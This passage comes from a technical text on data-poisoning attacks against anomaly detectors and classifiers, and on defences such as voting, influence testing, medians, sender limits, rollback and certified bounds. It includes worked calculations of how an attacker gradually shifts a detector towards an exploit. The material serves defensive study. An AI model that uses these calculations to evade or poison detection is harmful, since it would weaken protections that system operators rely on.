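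An attacker who keeps sending attack traffic for the same number of hours gets it accepted too. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish a legitimate change from a long-lasting attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. They add that the attacker would have to know or guess how fast the system adapts.

Kloft and Laskov object that the vote doesn't prevent poisoning, even if the existing micro-models also filter the training data for each new one. An attacker who knows the micro-models can send points that all of them accept. The next micro-model trains on those points, and the attacker can then send points slightly farther from the original normal data.

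For centroid micro-models, we can calculate how much the vote slows the attacker. Suppose he supplies all the data and each point must be accepted by 17 of the last 25 micro-models. He has moved the newest 17 farthest, so his points must be accepted by the oldest of those, which dates from 17 slices ago. He can place them one radius ahead of its centre, so in the long run he gains one radius every 17 slices. If all 25 must accept each point, he gains one radius every 25 slices. Without a vote, a detector that averages the last 25 slices moves one radius every 13. The vote therefore increases the time he needs to gain one radius from about 39 hours to between 51 and 75. It also reduces the fastest legitimate drift the detector can follow by the same factor.

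### Checking flagged traffic on a copy of the server

Cretu and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't learn from the traffic. The detector sends every flagged request to a shadow server, a copy of the real server with added instruments that show whether the request is an attack. The copy may take 44 times as long to answer, but it handles only flagged requests, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent the average delay grows by only about 4 per cent.

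Sending flagged requests to a shadow server makes false alarms much less harmful, so the operator can use a smaller radius. It doesn't directly stop poisoning, because attack points pass the detector and never reach the shadow server. Even if they did, they would probably pass, since a request made by combining ordinary requests doesn't harm the server.

If the operator returned everything the shadow server clears to the training set, the detector could learn from a sudden legitimate change, such as a new backup program. But the operator would lose the only protection that the original rule provides, because the attacker could send harmless requests from far outside the boundary and the shadow server would clear those too.

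### Testing a point's effect before admitting it

A point may look normal and still make the detector worse. Reject On Negative Impact is a defence that measures this directly. Udam Saini studied an early version in a 2008 master's thesis, and Nelson describes the procedure in his own thesis:

1. Start with a trusted, labelled training set, and draw several smaller training sets from it, each with a separate quiz set.
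2. Train a classifier on each small training set and record its accuracy on the quiz.
3. Add the candidate point, train again and record the change.
4. Do the same for a group of trusted points, to learn how much an ordinary point changes the accuracy.
5. Reject the candidate if its average effect is more than three standard deviations below the median effect of the trusted points.

Saini and Nelson designed this safeguard for spam filters, to counter e-mails containing thousands of dictionary words. One such e-mail can change the score of every word in it, so it may greatly affect the quiz results.

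A gradual attack on a centroid detector spreads the damage over many points. With 1,000 training points, one attack point moves the centre by a thousandth of a radius, which changes the labels of hardly any quiz items. Smaller training sets magnify the effect, so that with 20 points, one attack point moves the centre by 1/21 of a radius, or 0.048 radii. But they also magnify the effect of honest points. In bell-curve data with 100 features, an ordinary honest point lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre and the boundary lies at 12.2, so the best possible attack point moves the centre only 1.2 times as far as an ordinary one. Attack points differ from honest ones in that they all move the centre in the same direction. The quiz can reveal this only if it contains an intrusion that lies in that direction and close to the boundary.

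An operator could apply the same test to a whole day's accepted data, where the combined effect of the attack points is easier to detect. If the data fails, the operator loses that day's legitimate data along with the attack points.

The quiz set also goes out of date. When normal behaviour changes, points that represent the new behaviour may lower accuracy on the old quiz items, in which case the test will reject them. The test can also require a lot of computation. With five training sets, a server that receives 14,500 requests a day needs 72,500 retrainings a day, which is trivial for a mean but infeasible for most neural networks.

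### Asking people to label a sample

If a person labels a random sample, the operator gets labels that don't depend on the detector. The sample needs to come from all incoming data, including what the detector flagged, because otherwise it will lack the legitimate points that the attack has pushed outside the boundary.

The sample is likely to contain an attack point if attack points are common. If they make up 5.5 per cent of the traffic, a sample of 50 requests has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. The burst of 179 requests that could get the farthest exploit accepted makes up only 1.2 per cent of a day's traffic, so the chance falls to 46 per cent. Someone would have to inspect about 245 requests to raise it to 95 per cent.

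The main difficulty is recognising the attack point. Nelson pointed out that users who label the dictionary e-mails as spam are right, but the attack still works because the filter then associates ordinary words with spam. Similarly, a person may correctly call a stitched-together web request harmless. To spot the attack, they would have to judge whether an ordinary user would have sent the request, which is harder.

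If people can tell the difference, their labels also provide a fresh reference. In the bell-curve example, the mean of 50 honest points has a standard error of 0.043 radii, almost as large as the distance to the nearest exploit. With 1,000 points the error falls below 0.01 radii, which is small enough, but labelling them takes almost 17 hours at one minute per request. An operator might do that every few months to renew the reference for a limit on total displacement, but could hardly do it every night.

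### Averages that resist extreme points

Another safeguard lets the attacker's points into the training data but reduces their effect. Antidote, the robust traffic detector, replaced measures of variance with medians and resisted slow poisoning better than the ordinary version.

For a centroid detector, the obvious change is to replace the mean with the median. If an attacker supplies a share ν of the data and puts all of it on one side, the median of a single bell-curve feature moves to the point m where

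(1 − ν)·Φ(m) = ½

and Φ(m) is the share of honest data below m. Moving the attack points farther out makes no difference. With several features, the detector can take the median of each one separately. The table gives the displacement at which the centre settles, ignoring honest points that the detector flags:

| Attacker's share | Mean | Median, 1 feature | Median of each of 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
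| 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

With one feature, the median reduces the displacement by about 60 per cent. The attacker would need 31 per cent of the data instead of 15 to reach the farthest exploit. With 100 features, this advantage disappears if the direction of the target is spread evenly over them, because the attacker can push all 100 medians at once and their small movements add up.

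The median also doesn't help against an attacker who controls all the data. In a sliding window of n points, the median point is about n/2 arrivals old, and it was one radius ahead of the centre when it arrived. In the long run, the centre therefore moves one radius every n/2 points, the same rate as with a mean.

This protection also limits how far the detector adapts to honest minorities. If three users in ten start using a new application, a mean moves three tenths of the way towards their traffic, but the median of a single feature moves at most 0.17 radii, the same limit as if an attacker had sent the data.

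### Limits on each sender

In web traffic, many senders contribute to the training set, so the operator can limit how many points each may supply. If each address may have one point in a window of 1,000, an attacker who spreads his points evenly needs 55 addresses to reach the nearest exploit and 152 to reach the farthest. With a window of 14,500, those numbers rise to about 800 and 2,200.

Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on what an address or an account costs. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) notes that an attacker can inject data into a system trained on user data simply by creating an account. An operator who admits only established accounts, or counts a whole block of addresses as one sender, makes the attack more expensive but also learns more slowly about new users. An office whose employees all share one address would have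 very little influence on what the detector learns as normal.

Some systems have no separate senders to limit. In the water-plant attacks, all the poisoned data came through one sensor, and no other sensor measured that water level. An infected computer's outgoing e-mail also comes from a single machine.

### Waiting, and going back

Kloft and Laskov suggested holding new data for a day to measure the false-positive rate. This delay also removes the benefit of sending attack points in a burst.

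The detector could collect a full day of traffic, about 14,500 honest requests, and replace its whole training set once a day. The burst of 179 requests that was enough for the farthest exploit with a window of 1,000 would then move the centre only 0.012 radii. To move it 0.179 radii in one update, the attacker would have to send about 3,160 requests. The drawback is that the detector would evaluate each day's traffic using a model trained on the previous day's.

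Delay alone doesn't stop a patient attacker, who only has to wait for the next update. Delay helps more if new information can arrive in the meantime, such as a report from another site or a signature for a new exploit.

Rollback means keeping earlier versions of the detector and returning to one of them after discovering an attack. Choosing the version is hard because a slow attack has no obvious first day. In the example with a limit of 0.01 radii a night, the attacker reaches the farthest exploit on the eighteenth night. If the operator keeps only the last seven versions, the oldest dates from the eleventh or twelfth night and already contains more than half the damage.

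A centroid detector also allows a more selective repair. If the operator has stored the N accepted points and can identify the m attack points among them, he can subtract the attack points from the sum and divide by N − m. The repaired centroid still leaves out legitimate points that the detector rejected during the attack because its boundary had moved. To recover them, he has to also store the rejected data and retest it after the repair. If he can't identify the attack points, he has to give up everything the detector has learned since the chosen version, including real changes in behaviour, and the false alarms that retraining had removed will come back.

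### Proofs about the worst attack

Testing a defence against some attacks doesn't rule out a better attack, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. They studied classifiers that remove outliers from each class and then train on the rest. They assumed that the attacker knows the clean data and the algorithm, and can add points equal in number to a given percentage of the clean data.

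If the outlier filter is fixed in advance, the algorithm alternates between finding the point that the current classifier gets most wrong, among those the filter would accept, and adjusting the classifier to do better on the clean data and that point together. Each round gives an upper limit on the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The points it finds form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the upper limit allows, no other attack can be much worse.

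The guarantee is approximate. It assumes that the classifier performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter.

The results depended heavily on the data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, with a filter built around the true class centres and 30 per cent poison, no tested attack raised the error above 4 per cent, and the certified limit was 7 per cent. On film reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews have many features that are only weakly related to the verdict, which gives an attacker more freedom to craft poison that passes the filter.

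The filter in those tests used the true class centres, which no real operator knows. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested a filter that calculates the centres from the data it is cleaning. With up to 5 per cent poison, they could still certify the digit classifier. With 30 per cent, an attack raised its error to 40 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit for the fixed filter. The attacker's points had shifted the centres, so the filter let through points that a fixed one would have removed.

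The centroid detector is a simple example of the same difference. If every new point must lie within one radius of the first centre, an attacker who controls a share ν of the data can move the centre at most ν radii. If the test uses the current centre instead, the limit is ν/(1 − ν) radii. Anchoring the test to the first centre hardly helps when the attacker has 5 per cent of the data, because it lowers the limit only from 0.053 to 0.050 radii. It lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5 when the attacker has half the data, and from 9 to 0.9 when the attacker has 90 per cent.

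These certificates cover a single round of training on data whose honest part doesn't change. An operator could keep the same filter through many retrainings, but as normal behaviour drifts, the filter removes more and more honest data. The operator eventually has to move it, and the guarantee then depends on the quality of the data used to choose its new position.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Attack that remains | Cost to honest adaptation |
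|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each update | Sudden large shifts | Many small shifts in one direction | Slower response to sudden change |
| Limit on total displacement | Any target beyond the limit | Targets just outside the boundary | No adaptation beyond the limit until someone verifies a new reference |
| Pull towards a reference | Unlimited drift, even if the attacker sends all the data | Targets within n/λ radii | Follows only part of any lasting change |
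| Retesting on known intrusions | Drift towards an intrusion in the set | Drift towards anything else | None until an alarm |
| Voting among time slices | Attacks confined to a few slices | Attacks that persist through most slices | New behaviour waits two to three days in the examples above |
| Testing each point's effect | Single points that do visible damage | Many points that each do very little | Rejects new behaviour if the quiz set is old |
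| Human labels on a sample | Attack points that people can recognise | Points that look harmless | Little, but many hours of work |
| Medians instead of means | Much of the pull from a small share of data with few features | Even pressure on many features, or control of half the data | Slow to learn what a minority does |
| Limit per sender | Flooding from a few addresses | Many addresses, or a single shared source | Under-represents heavy users and shared addresses |
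| Daily updates | Short bursts | A sustained share of the traffic | Up to a day behind |
| Rollback | Lasting damage from an attack that someone discovers | Undiscovered attacks, and those older than the stored versions | Loses what the detector has learned since |
| Fixed outlier filter | Attacks that shift the filter itself | Points that pass the fixed filter | Removes more honest data as behaviour changes |
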